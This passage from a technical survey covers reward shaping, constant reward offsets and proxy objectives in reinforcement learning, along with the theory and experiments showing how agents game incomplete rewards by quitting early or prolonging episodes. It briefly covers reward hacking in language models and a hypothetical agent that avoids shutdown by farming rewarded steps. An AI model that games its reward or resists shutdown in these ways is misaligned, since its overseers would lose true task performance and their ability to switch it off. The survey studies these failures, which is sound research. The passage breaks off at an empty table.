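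Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to zero at whatever state an episode stops in. The final shaping reward then subtracts the potential the agent has accumulated, so the shaped return differs from the original only by −Φ(s₀). The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it without stopping. Grześ had earlier proposed making the last shaping reward zero, but that fails because the potential of the second-last state remains in the return and can differ between endings just as much.

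*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) also sets the final potential to zero when a time limit cuts off an episode. This is correct if the learning code treats the cut-off as a real ending. If the code instead estimates the reward still to come, as Gymnasium's documentation recommends after a truncation, that estimate already has the potential subtracted from it. The final potential should then keep its value, because setting it to zero would make the code subtract a potential it never added.

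The same device can make exploration bonuses safer. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) converts such bonuses into potential-based form and sets the last potential of each episode to zero, so that the agent can't gain reward by choosing where to end. The bonuses could then help an agent in a learning trap explore without changing which policy is best.

Correct shaping doesn't help an agent whose reward has the wrong optimum, because it preserves the original ranking. The exit would still come first if shaping were added to the delivery robot's original proxy. Müller and Kudenko note that the incentive to end in a goal state has to come from the original reward because shaping can't create it. If the designer broke Grześ's rule and left a potential of 2 on the delivery point and 0 on the exit, the robot would deliver, but only because the leftover potential works as a delivery bonus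 of 2.

### Why some sources call a constant offset harmless

Kobayashi states, citing Ng and colleagues, that adding an offset to the reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. This is compatible with the result that an offset can change the optimal policy in variable-horizon tasks, because the two claims rest on different assumptions about what happens after an episode ends.

With γ below 1, a constant offset is itself a case of potential-based shaping. Give every state the same potential, Φ = −c/(1 − γ), and the shaping reward on every move is

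γΦ − Φ = −(1 − γ)Φ = c

In a task that never ends, the offset therefore raises the value of every state by c/(1 − γ) and does not change how the actions rank. *Relative Value Learning* (2026) proves this as a lemma. Honda and colleagues also rely on it when they subtract the car's average reward from the reward at every step to stabilize learning. This is safe because their version of the task has no terminal state.

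If the task can end, Grześ's rule applies, and the potential must be zero at the final state. A harmless offset therefore adds c on every step except the last, where it adds 0 − Φ, or c/(1 − γ). This is the discounted sum the agent would have received if c had continued forever. Ordinary code adds only c on the last step and nothing afterwards, so it leaves out γc/(1 − γ). With c = −10 and γ = 0.99, the agent avoids a further penalty of 990 by ending the episode.

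Müller and Kudenko make this correction to an earlier paper by Sun and colleagues, which had also analysed constant shifts without the condition on terminal states. Kobayashi's remark holds if termination interrupts a task whose rewards, including the offset, would otherwise have continued. It fails under the standard target that Kobayashi criticises, which sets the terminal value to zero. In Kobayashi's own simulations, subtracting 10 from each reward stopped the standard method from learning to balance a pendulum, which is evidence against the unqualified remark.

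The abstract of the 1999 paper may have contributed to the misreading. It lists "the positive linear transformation familiar from utility theory", which can include adding a constant, among the changes that preserve the optimal policy. But utility theory normally assigns one number to a whole outcome. Adding 5 to the return of every episode can't change which episode is preferred, but adding 5 to the reward at every step can if the episodes differ in length.

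Without discounting, a constant potential produces no offset, because γΦ − Φ is zero. A potential of −c times the number of steps remaining produces an offset of c, because it rises by c with each step. It also reaches zero at the end, as Grześ's rule requires. The designer can define this potential only if the state determines how many steps remain, as it does when all episodes from that state are equally long. If the agent can choose when to stop, the number of steps remaining also depends on its policy, so the designer can't define the potential from the state alone.

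### Rewards learned from human comparisons

So far the constant has come from a designer. It can also come from a learning method that has no way of determining it. In one common approach, people watch two short segments of behaviour and say which they prefer, and a program fits a reward function to their answers. It usually assumes that the chance of preferring segment A to segment B depends only on the difference between their total rewards:

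P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^−(R_A − R_B))

where R_A and R_B are the sums of the rewards in each segment. Knox and colleagues call this the *partial return* model. Add c to every reward, and both sums rise by c times the segment length. If the segments are equally long, the difference stays the same, and so does every predicted preference. Even an unlimited supply of comparisons therefore can't tell a reward function from a copy of it with 10 subtracted from every step.

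Reward functions that fit the answers equally well can still call for opposite behaviour. Some make every step's reward negative, so the agent gains by quitting, and others make every step's reward positive, so it gains by never finishing. Some detail of the software determines which function is chosen. In earlier work, Knox and colleagues list several such details, including normalising the rewards, squashing them into a fixed range and penalising large parameters. All of these settle the constant for reasons unrelated to whether people want the episode to end.

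Forcing every episode to the same length also avoids the problem, and Knox and colleagues suspect this partly explains why researchers do it so often. The constant is still unknown, but it doesn't matter unless someone uses the learned reward in a task that the agent can end.

Their own repair is to fix the absorbing state's reward at zero and include segments in which the episode ends early, filling the remaining steps with absorbing-state transitions. Suppose that segment A ends after two steps and has one absorbing step added, while segment B has three ordinary steps. Adding c to the reward for each ordinary step now raises A's total by 2c and B's by 3c. This changes the predicted preference, so people's answers provide evidence about c.

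Knox and colleagues tested this effect using preferences from human volunteers in a grid-based delivery game. Reaching the destination earned 50 points, hitting a sheep lost 50 and ended the episode, and most ordinary steps lost 1 or 2. They scored the learned policies on a scale where 1 was optimal and 0 matched random moves. When they removed the comparisons that included early endings, the partial return model's policy scored −12.7. With those comparisons included, the model's policies were near-optimal even when they split the data into five or ten parts and learned from each separately.

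A score as low as −12.7 probably means that the agent never finished and kept accumulating step penalties, since even the worst ending in the game carried a penalty of only 50. The experiment is strong evidence that the missing constant matters in practice, but it isn't an example of quitting.

Knox and colleagues call the repair imperfect. Setting the absorbing state to zero assumes that the volunteers regard the time after the end as worthless, though they never said so. If finishing frees a robot for other useful work, people may value an early ending for that reason, and the program will infer the wrong preferences from their answers.

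Knox and colleagues prefer to change the model of how people choose. In their *regret* model, people judge a segment by how far its decisions fall short of the best available ones. Suppose every step costs 1, and one segment shows two steps towards the goal while another shows two steps away from it. The partial return model predicts indifference, because both total −2. The regret model predicts that people will favour the first. A constant that changed which actions were best would also change the regrets, so comparisons can rule it out. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind identify a reward function with the right optimal policies, and in the delivery game the model scored 0.999 even without the early endings. However, the regret model makes a stronger assumption about people, who have to recognise good decisions when they see them.

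Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) show in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* that if people do judge by regret, programs that assume partial return learn an estimate of each action's *advantage* instead of a reward. An action's advantage is how much worse it is than the best action in the same state, so the best action always has a true advantage of zero. If the advantages are exact, an agent can treat them as rewards and still find the right policy.

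Small errors in the estimates bring the old problem back. If the estimates around some loop (a path that returns to its starting state) add up to slightly more than zero, an agent that treats them as undiscounted rewards can collect an unlimited total by repeating the loop forever. If every loop adds up to less than zero, the agent will always end the episode, whether or not it should. Knox and colleagues checked this in 1,080 runs on 90 small grids, comparing such an agent with one that took the action of highest estimated advantage. The two performed differently in 75 runs, and the sign of the highest loop total correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of them. Adding absorbing-state transitions moved the estimates closer to zero, but an arbitrary bias towards or against ending often remained.

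Chatbots trained with the same method are less exposed to this fault. According to Knox and colleagues, the early systems, including ChatGPT, treated each complete response as a single action and didn't add up rewards across a conversation. Each episode then contains one decision, so adding a constant to the reward raises it equally for all responses. The constant would matter if a developer summed the learned reward over several turns and let the model decide when to stop.

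## Theory: when an incomplete objective can be gamed

An added constant can make an agent quit even if its reward function measures everything the designer cares about. The delivery robot's proxy has a simpler fault, since it doesn't count deliveries. Researchers have proved several results about when an omission like this lets an agent raise the proxy return while lowering the true one. Most of the proofs start by describing a policy by how often it does each thing.

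### Policies as visit counts

A policy's *visit counts* record how many times, on average, it takes each action in each state during an episode. If the return discounts later rewards, the counts discount later visits in the same way. Write F(s, a) for the count of action a in state s. The policy's expected return is then

J = sum of R(s, a) × F(s, a) over all states and actions

A policy's return is the sum of its visit counts, each weighted by the reward function. The return is therefore linear in the counts. If one policy's counts lie halfway between those of two others, its return is also halfway between theirs, whatever the reward function.

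For the delivery robot, we can group the counts into average numbers of steps, wet cells and deliveries. The proxy return is −0.1 per step and −1 per wet cell, and the true return adds 10 per delivery. A robot that flips a coin at the start between the detour and the exit averages 5.5 steps, 0.5 wet cells and 0.5 deliveries. Its true return is 5 − 0.55 − 0.5, or 3.95, which is halfway between the detour's 8.0 and the exit's −0.1.

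### When a proxy is unhackable

The definition that Skalse and colleagues give compares policies in pairs. A proxy is hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

If there is no such pair, the proxy is unhackable. A tie under either objective does no harm.

The robot's four policies make six pairs, and the proxy reverses three of them. It ranks the exit above both delivery routes, and standing still above the direct route through the puddle. It ties standing still with the detour and ranks the other two pairs correctly. Removing the exit would leave the proxy hackable, because the reversal between standing still and the direct route would remain.

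A proxy is unhackable if it is *trivial*, meaning that it gives every policy the same return, or *equivalent*, meaning that it ranks all policies exactly as the true objective does. The main theorem is that no other unhackable proxies exist if the set of policies contains an open set, which roughly means that it includes some policy and every policy with sufficiently similar action probabilities. The theorem requires finite numbers of states and actions but no assumptions about how the environment responds to the agent.

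The set of all policies, including those that choose actions partly at random, meets this condition. Narrowing the set often doesn't help, because Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem also covers the set of all policies within a fixed margin of the best proxy return and the set of all nearly deterministic policies.

The result is so strong because a policy's return is linear in its visit counts. Small changes to the policy's action probabilities can shift these counts slightly in any direction the environment allows. Each reward function has one direction in which the return rises fastest. If these directions differ for the proxy and the true objective, some small shift raises one return and lowers the other. If they are the same, the two objectives rank all policies identically.

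A proxy that is unhackable on a fixed set of policies can become hackable when the robot can choose among them at random. For example, a proxy that gives a reward of 1 for a delivery and ignores costs is unhackable on the robot's four policies, because it ties the two delivery routes and ranks both above the exit and standing still. But a robot that takes the detour 70% of the time and otherwise leaves by the exit has a true return of 5.57, compared with 5.4 for the direct route. The proxy still ranks the direct route higher, because a robot on that route delivers every time.

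Finite sets of policies allow more unhackable proxies because there are gaps between the policies' visit counts. If we gradually change the true reward function into one that reverses the ranking of some pair of policies, we must pass through a reward function that ties them. At the first tie, no pair has been reversed yet. Skalse and colleagues use this argument to show that finite sets have unhackable proxies that are neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward.

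Their original statement required only two policies with different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by requiring that the visit counts not all lie on one line. With only the robot's two delivery routes, for example, a proxy can tie them, rank them correctly or reverse them, so any unhackable proxy is either trivial or equivalent to the true objective.

A finite environment has finitely many deterministic policies, but this is only limited reassurance, because many learning algorithms pass through random policies before reaching a deterministic one.

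Skalse and colleagues also give a rule of thumb for omissions, based on a robot that cleans three rooms of equal value. Rewarding it for only two of the rooms is unhackable if it cleans or skips each room without randomness. Rewarding it for only one is hackable, because cleaning that room then outranks cleaning both of the others. In this example, omissions are safe as long as their combined value is no greater than the value of any single thing the proxy includes. The delivery robot's designer left out a term worth 10 and kept penalties of 1 and 0.1.

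### What happens to the features a proxy omits

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model the world as L quantities that a person values. More of any quantity is always better for the person, but it uses up a shared resource, so the person can't have unlimited amounts of everything. Each quantity has a minimum. The proxy depends on fewer than L of the quantities, and a robot gradually changes the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

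If the world settles into a final state, every quantity the proxy leaves out ends up at its minimum, because the robot could otherwise lower one further and spend the freed resource on something the proxy counts. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that this isn't surprising and may not even be bad.

Their main theorem gives conditions under which optimising an incomplete proxy is harmful. Suppose that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, as tends to happen when each quantity has diminishing returns. Then optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level, provided that the minimum possible value of an omitted quantity is low enough. In their example, a website ranks content by advertising revenue and quality of engagement, and its proxy omits the diversity of the content and the community's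 well-being. Overall utility rises at first, then falls as the ranking sacrifices more diversity and well-being.

Early termination fits the result about floors better than it fits the main theorem. Deliveries compete with the proxy's features because each one takes steps and crosses wet cells. If we treat the robot's delivery rate as a quantity between 0 and 1, training drives it to its floor of 0. But the designer's loss is limited to one delivery per attempt, which leaves the designer at −0.1. The proxy's gains are also limited, since every attempt has a proxy cost of at least 0.1. The main theorem would be more relevant if the harm could keep growing, for instance if the parcels held medicine for a hospital whose supply was running out.

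One remedy in the paper is to hold the omitted quantities fixed, so that any gain in the proxy also improves the true objective. A robot that always delivers, and must keep doing so, can raise its proxy return only by lowering the proxy cost of its deliveries, so it takes the detour. But a designer who has forgotten a quantity won't know to hold it fixed.

The other remedy is for a person to update the proxy regularly or switch the robot off. Without further assumptions, the best plan for the worst case is to switch the robot off immediately, because it might destroy much of something the proxy omits before the next check. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell get a better guarantee by assuming that the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly. The person can then keep the proxy focused on whatever currently adds the most utility per unit of resource. A robot that quits on its first move violates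 the assumption of slow change, so regular checks can only correct its later attempts.

### The angle between the proxy and the true reward

Goodhart's law is often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses visit counts to explain why the true return often rises at first and then falls as training raises the proxy.

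The visit counts that policies can achieve in an environment form a polytope, a solid with flat faces and corners, usually in many dimensions. Every corner corresponds to a policy that never chooses at random. Each reward function defines a direction within the polytope, the one in which the return rises fastest. The angle between two such directions measures how much the reward functions disagree, and it is zero exactly when they rank all policies the same way.

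We can draw this for the delivery robot by letting it make one random choice among its four routes at the start. Its visit counts are then the four route probabilities, and the polytope is a tetrahedron with one route at each corner. We find the angle between the proxy and the true objective by listing the four routes' returns under each, subtracting each list's average, and measuring the angle between the two resulting vectors. It is about 118°. Adding a delivery bonus of 2 to the proxy reduces the angle to 80°, and a bonus of 5 reduces it to 23°.

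Now suppose training starts at a random policy inside the polytope and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest:

1. At first it moves straight along the proxy's arrow. If the angle to the true arrow is less than 90°, the true return rises too.
2. When it reaches a face, it can't go any further in that direction, so it turns and slides along the face.
3. The new direction may point away from the true arrow. If so, the true return starts to fall while the proxy return continues to rise.
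4. Each further face forces another turn and brings another risk of a fall, until training reaches the proxy's best policy.

The true return can begin to fall at a face only if the angle between the proxy and the true reward is larger than the angle between the proxy's arrow and the perpendicular to that face. A fall is therefore less likely when the proxy and the true reward point in similar directions. Longer training makes a fall more likely because the angle between the proxy's arrow and the perpendicular is smaller at the faces the path reaches later.

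The robot's original proxy is worse than this picture suggests. At 118°, the first move already lowers the true return, so there is no good point at which to stop. The true return starts at 2.8, for a robot that picks its route at random, and ends at −0.1.

For smaller angles, Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule. The designer needs an upper limit θ on the angle, and stops before the first move for which

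(rise in proxy return) ÷ (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the proxy's arrow)

The left side measures how well the move lines up with the proxy. Once it drops below the right side, the move would lower the return under some reward function within θ of the proxy, which could be the true one. With θ = 30°, for example, training stops when the proxy return is rising less than half as fast, per unit of distance, as it did at the start.

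This guarantees that the true return never falls during training, provided that θ really is an upper limit, but it can also stop training much too soon. With a delivery bonus of 2, the angle is 80° and the detour is the best policy under both objectives. If training starts from a random choice of route, the rule stops it at the first face, where the true return is about 3.4, although training to the end would have reached 8.0.

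Karwowski and colleagues measured how often the true return fell in small simulated environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated ones. They blended random pairs of reward functions to get proxies at various distances from the true reward. The true return dropped from its peak in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. Most of these environments combined penalties on ordinary steps with rewards at terminal states, so they resemble the tasks in which agents quit. But the figure includes drops of every kind and depends on how the researchers drew the rewards, so it is weak evidence of how often real designs fail.

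The stopping rule prevented every drop, but it also lost 10% to 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the type of environment. The losses were smallest in the randomly generated environments, where the median loss was close to zero, and largest in grids with a cliff the agent could slip off. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend the rule mainly for cases where avoiding a drop is essential.

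### Proxies that track the true reward until training changes behaviour

Nearly every practical proxy is hackable by the standard of Skalse and colleagues. *Correlated Proxies* objects that this standard is too restrictive, and starts from how designers choose proxies. They imagine ordinary behaviour and pick a measure that tracks the true objective under that behaviour. For example, average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes when people drive normally. But in a traffic simulator, self-driving cars trained to raise average speed blocked the highway's on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moved freely while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

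The paper's definition, given earlier, compares the optimised policy with a base policy under which the proxy and true rewards have a positive correlation, r. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this definition, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls it less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues.

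The correlation is over individual steps, and for the delivery robot it is lower than the correlation over whole episodes. Among policies that always deliver, the true return of an episode is exactly 10 minus its cost, so the correlation between true and proxy returns is exactly 1. Single-step rewards agree less well because the last step of a delivery earns 9.9 under the true objective and −0.1 under the proxy. If we weight all steps equally and ignore the time after delivery, the correlation is about 0.21 for a base policy that takes the detour and about 0.70 for one that takes the direct route. Both are positive, so the proxy qualifies as reasonable. It is also hackable, since its best policy earns a true return of −0.1, far less than either base policy.

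The definition leads to a repair. *Correlated Proxies* proves that, for any new policy that does only things the base policy sometimes does,

(true gain)/σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [(proxy gain)/σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Each gain is relative to the base policy, and each σ is the standard deviation of the corresponding reward under that policy. The χ² term measures how far the new policy's visit counts have moved from the base policy's, and it grows very large if the new policy often does something that the base policy rarely did. The designer can therefore train the agent on the proxy return minus λ√χ², with λ = σ_proxy × √(1 − r²).

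Suppose the robot again chooses one route per episode, and the base policy splits almost evenly between the two delivery routes but leaves by the exit once in 1,000 episodes. The correlation is then 0.97 and λ is about 0.31. Always leaving by the exit raises the proxy return by 3.2, but χ² is 999, so the penalty is about 9.9. Always taking the detour raises the proxy return by 1.3, with a penalty of 0.3. The best policy under the penalised score takes the detour about 99% of the time.

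If the base policy never leaves by the exit, the correlation in this one-choice version is exactly 1 and λ is zero. Then only the theorem's condition that the robot take only actions the base policy sometimes took prevents it from leaving. A designer who calculated the penalty from perfect delivery records and forgot that condition would have no protection against the robot leaving early.

*Correlated Proxies* tests the χ² penalty on visit counts in five tasks, which are traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing, a chatbot and a small grid in which a robot waters tomatoes. Training on the proxy alone gave a lower true reward than the base policy in all five. In the insulin task, where the proxy prioritized saving money, the true reward fell from about −73,000 to −599,000. Training with the penalty gave a higher true reward than the base policy in every task.

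Those results use the best of several penalty weights for each task. A designer who couldn't measure the true reward would have trouble picking that weight, so the results show what the repair can do when well tuned. The failures the paper describes also don't involve quitting. In the tomato task, the proxy rewarded the robot for standing in a sprinkler, where all the plants appeared to be watered.

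### Rewarding a step towards the goal

A proxy can also include too much. If it rewards a step toward the goal as though that step were valuable in itself, the agent may keep collecting that reward and never finish. This is the reverse of the delivery robot's failure, because the agent gains by prolonging the episode.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses a three-state example to show how little it takes for an incomplete objective to be gamed. An agent spends most of its time in a common state that gives no reward. At each step that it tries to leave, it has a small probability ε of reaching an intermediate state, which gives a reward of −1. From there it can stay or move on to the goal, which gives a large reward M and returns it to the common state. The true objective is the average reward per step.

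With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, always moving on earns about 0.97 per step under the true objective, while staying in the intermediate state earns −1. Suppose the proxy gives the intermediate state a reward of 5, one-twentieth of the goal's. Under the proxy, staying there earns 5 per step, while moving on earns only about 1.03 because each visit to the goal leads to another long wait. The agent therefore stays, which gives it the worst possible average under the true objective.

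Marklund and colleagues prove a general version of this result for this environment. They call a proxy *conflated* if it blends the true reward with the value of each state, meaning the reward a person can expect to follow from it. The policy that maximizes such a proxy earns −1 when M is large enough and ε is small enough, however slight the blend.

Human comparisons can produce blends like this. People may prefer a segment of behaviour because it ends somewhere promising, but the partial return model described earlier doesn't account for where a segment ends. If people compare single moves from the same state, and these comparisons together link all the states, a program that uses this model learns the value of each state instead of its reward.

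The theorem about slight blends covers only the three-state example, but Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever an agent can't often return to the most rewarding states but can easily stay in promising ones that give little true reward. They cite an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the agent has to cross a ladder to get a key and complete the level. Completing the level ended the game and all further reward. The learned reward function favoured the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed there indefinitely.

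They also describe a hypothetical agent whose user wants it to shut down. If the proxy rewards each step towards shutting down, the agent may keep taking such steps and remain switched on. The potential-based shaping described earlier avoids this problem.

### Whether a learner will find the flaw

The main objection to these theorems is that they show gaming is possible without showing that any particular learner will do it. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that knowing a proxy is hackable is not enough to determine whether the policy it produces is beneficial or harmful.

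For example, the delivery robot's proxy is still hackable if the delivery bonus is 9 instead of the correct 10. A robot that takes the detour 65% of the time and otherwise quits scores higher under the proxy than one that always drives through the puddle, but lower under the true objective. The best policy under both objectives is still to take the detour every time, so training all the way to the best policy would do no harm.

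Skalse and colleagues accept the point, writing that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition counts every reversed pair, including pairs that training would never reach. They note that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, even if its proxy would rank that behaviour too low. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) similarly distinguishes the largest gap between proxy and true return in a class of policies from the gap that training encounters. The second gap also depends on the search procedure and its budget.

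A small calculation shows how much the search matters. The robot chooses between the direct route, the detour and the exit, using the original proxy with no bonus. At first it chooses the exit once in 1,000 attempts and splits the rest evenly between the other two routes. Each round of training multiplies the probability of each route by e raised to its proxy return, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

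| Round | Chance of quitting | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | −3.30 | 6.69 |
| 1 | 1.2% | −2.15 | 7.72 |
| 2 | 8.2% | −1.86 | 7.32 |
| 3 | 37.4% | −1.29 | 4.97 |
| 4 | 80.0% | −0.48 | 1.52 |
| 5 | 96.4% | −0.17 | 0.19 |

The true return improves at first because the robot learns to avoid the puddle, then collapses as it learns to quit. If the robot had started with no chance of choosing the exit, the same training would have led it to the detour and a true return of 8.0.

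This supports the objection only if the learner never tries the exit. Making the exit 1,000 times rarer at the start delays the collapse by fewer than four rounds, because each round multiplies the odds of quitting rather than taking the detour by 6.7. Quitting is also much easier to discover than a solution to climate change, because it takes a single action. A robot that begins by acting at random will probably try it within its first few attempts.

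Recent work on language models suggests that the onset of reward hacking is partly predictable. Before reinforcement learning starts, *SimHack* (2026) forecasts when detectable hacking will begin. Its forecasts captured how the onset shifted with model size, learning rate, the number of attempts per prompt and the order of the prompts. In the settings of *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), where the reward function gave reward for both the intended behaviour and a known hack, standard training converged to a high rate of hacking. Outcomes vary more when nobody has planted a hack in advance. Skalse and colleagues cite tests that Pan and colleagues ran on hand-built proxies, in which hacking appeared in five of nine settings.

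## Experiments on simulated agents that can end their own episodes

According to the theory, agents will tend to quit when ordinary steps give negative rewards and the time after an episode ends counts as zero reward. Researchers can test this in a simulator by changing the sign of the rewards while keeping the task, physics and learning algorithm the same. Much of the evidence comes from imitation learning, where the sign can depend on a seemingly harmless choice of reward formula.

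### Three ways to reward an imitator

Kostrikov and colleagues studied *adversarial imitation learning*, the kind mentioned earlier in which a second network scores the agent on its resemblance to an expert. This network, the discriminator, takes a state and an action and estimates the probability D that they came from the expert rather than the agent. Researchers have used several formulas to turn D into a reward:

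| Reward | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive: −log(1 − D) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| Always negative: log D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| Mixed sign: log D − log(1 − D) | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |

If all episodes were equally long, any of these formulas would give the agent a reason to copy the expert. When the agent can affect the length, the always-positive reward also causes survival bias, and the always-negative reward causes termination bias. With the mixed-sign reward, an untrained agent mostly loses reward. At D = 0.1, for example, a simulated robot loses 2.2 per step and can stop the loss by falling over.

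Kostrikov and colleagues tested how well an agent could do from the reward's sign alone by using an untrained discriminator that gave D = 0.5 for everything. With the always-positive formula, the agent received 0.69 on every step and no information about the expert. They tried this on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. The agent still scored about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score and more than an agent trained to copy the demonstrations directly. Hopper's own reward includes a bonus for every step it stays up, which adds up to 1,000 over a full episode according to *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021). The agent may therefore have learned little beyond staying upright.

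The same formula failed on two tasks that rewarded speed, in which a simulated Kuka robot arm had to reach one of three blocks or push one block against another in as few frames as possible. People wearing virtual-reality headsets recorded 600 demonstrations. An agent with the always-positive reward completely failed to imitate them, because it gained more by staying near the expert's path than by finishing. When Kostrikov and colleagues added their learned reward for the absorbing state, the agent quickly learned from the same recordings.

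The arm's failure was survival bias, meaning that it prolonged episodes instead of ending them early. For the mixed-sign reward, they compared agents with and without the learned absorbing-state reward and concluded that agents need that learned reward to avoid ending episodes early.

Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, repeated the comparison on a much larger scale, training more than 500,000 agents across ten tasks. In five of the tasks, the episode ends early if the robot falls or drops a pen. On these five, the always-negative reward often did worst and the always-positive reward often did best. The always-positive reward's large advantage disappeared once the agents also learned a reward for the absorbing state.

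These results are strong evidence that the treatment of endings caused the gap. Orsini and colleagues varied dozens of other settings at random and compared agents near the top of each group, so a few badly tuned runs can't explain it. But the sign wasn't the only thing that mattered, because the always-positive formula still did best with human demonstrations after the correction.

### When a bias looks like skill

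*DERAIL* tested the same problem in a much smaller setting, with the two diagnostic tasks described earlier. Each task has three states and a limit of ten steps. An agent that leaves as soon as it can collects two rewards, and one that never leaves collects ten, so the expert stays when every reward is +1 and leaves when every reward is −1.

*DERAIL* tested three implementations of one algorithm, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), with 15 random seeds each. Two, from the software libraries imitation and Stable Baselines, matched the expert on the +1 task and did worse than random on the −1 task. The third, by Justin Fu, did the reverse. A researcher who ran only the task that an implementation passed could easily have concluded that it had learned from the expert.

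The documentation for the imitation library warns about variable-horizon tasks in general. It explains that termination conditions speed up training by removing steps where the agent can no longer affect the outcome, but designers must choose the conditions carefully for each task.

On *DERAIL*'s tasks, a program that learned from preferences matched the expert in some runs and did no better than random in others, with no consistent bias in either direction. It compared only segments of equal length, which can't reveal the missing constant discussed earlier, so the agent kept whatever reward function its network had started with.

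A frozen discriminator, as in the Hopper experiment, is a simple way to check for this kind of false success. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara used one in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*. In a small empty room whose only exit was the goal, an agent that received the same negative reward on every step reached the goal in all of its test attempts. It had learned nothing from the expert, and reached the goal because leaving the room ended the negative rewards.

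### Tasks with more than one way to end

Jena and colleagues then tried tasks in which an agent could also end the episode by failing. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red door counts as success. In RedBlueDoors, the agent should open the red door and then the blue one, but opening the blue door ends the episode even if the red door is still closed. In DistShift, the agent has to cross a room without touching lava, and touching the lava also ends the episode. The expert always completed the task.

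The table gives the success rates for these tasks and for two others, the empty room and a room with a locked door (DoorKey), which end only at the goal. "Neutral" is the paper's name for the mixed-sign reward.

| Method | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always negative | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
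| Always negative, frozen discriminator | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Learned absorbing-state reward | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Neutral | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

The always-positive agents kept going until time ran out. With the frozen discriminator, the GoToDoor agent went to the nearest door, whatever its colour. With a working discriminator, agents given the always-negative reward did much better, but some of their attempts still failed because they ended early. In GoToDoor, their episodes were shorter than those of the neutral agents, and fewer ended at the red door.

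The learned absorbing-state reward did badly in GoToDoor, probably because it treats all endings alike. Jena and colleagues built their own version of the method by Kostrikov and colleagues, with a different kind of learning algorithm, so this result isn't quite a test of the original.

The evidence favoring the neutral reward over the always-negative one is fairly weak. Each percentage comes from 20 attempts by each of three trained agents, so 97% and 93% differ by only two or three attempts out of 60. The gap in DistShift is larger, at about seven attempts, but attempts by the same agent are not independent.

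Jena and colleagues' argument for this formula appears to contradict Kostrikov and colleagues' finding that it made agents quit. The argument assumes a perfect discriminator, which gives +R for every action the expert would take and −R for every other action, so an agent that stops early misses out on positive rewards. But an agent early in training takes few of the expert's actions, so it mostly receives −R and still gains by stopping. It may match the expert fairly often in a small grid, where it has only a few moves to choose from, but probably won't when it has to coordinate several joints.

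Wang (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, tested the formulas on simulated robots, and the results fit this explanation. The scores below are for agents trained with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. A score of about 1 matches the expert.

| Task | Always positive | Always negative | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| BipedalWalker | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
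| Hopper | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Walker2d | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Reacher | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

HalfCheetah and Reacher run for a fixed number of steps, so the agent can't gain by ending an episode early. All three reward formulas worked in these two tasks. In the other four tasks, a failure such as a fall ends the episode. The always-negative reward failed in all four, and the neutral reward did little better.

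Wang concludes that a bias towards ending is much more common than a bias towards surviving. The choice of tasks explains part of this, because in four of the six tasks the robot has to stay on its feet, and an always-positive reward encourages that anyway.

When Wang replaced PPO with another algorithm, TD3, the neutral reward worked very well on BipedalWalker, so a reward formula's success depends partly on the learning algorithm. A reward of e^D always lies between 1 and about 2.7, which removes the agent's reason to end an episode early, but it still failed on Ant and scored only 0.2 on Walker2d. Wang suspects that giving a reward of at least 1 for obviously unconvincing behaviour hinders early learning.

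### Shifting the rewards in a balancing task

Kobayashi tested the problem outside imitation learning, with rewards written by hand. In the main task, an agent has to balance a double pendulum, and the episode ends if the pendulum topples. The original rewards are positive, up to 10 per step. Subtracting 10 makes them zero or negative without changing which positions are better.

For each condition, Kobayashi trained 12 agents with different random seeds for 2,000 episodes. The table gives their mean return with the standard terminal value of zero and with Kobayashi's correction. It covers two physics simulators, MuJoCo and PyBullet, and learners based on PPO and SAC, another common algorithm.

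| Learner and simulator | Zero, positive rewards | Zero, negative rewards | Corrected, positive rewards | Corrected, negative rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
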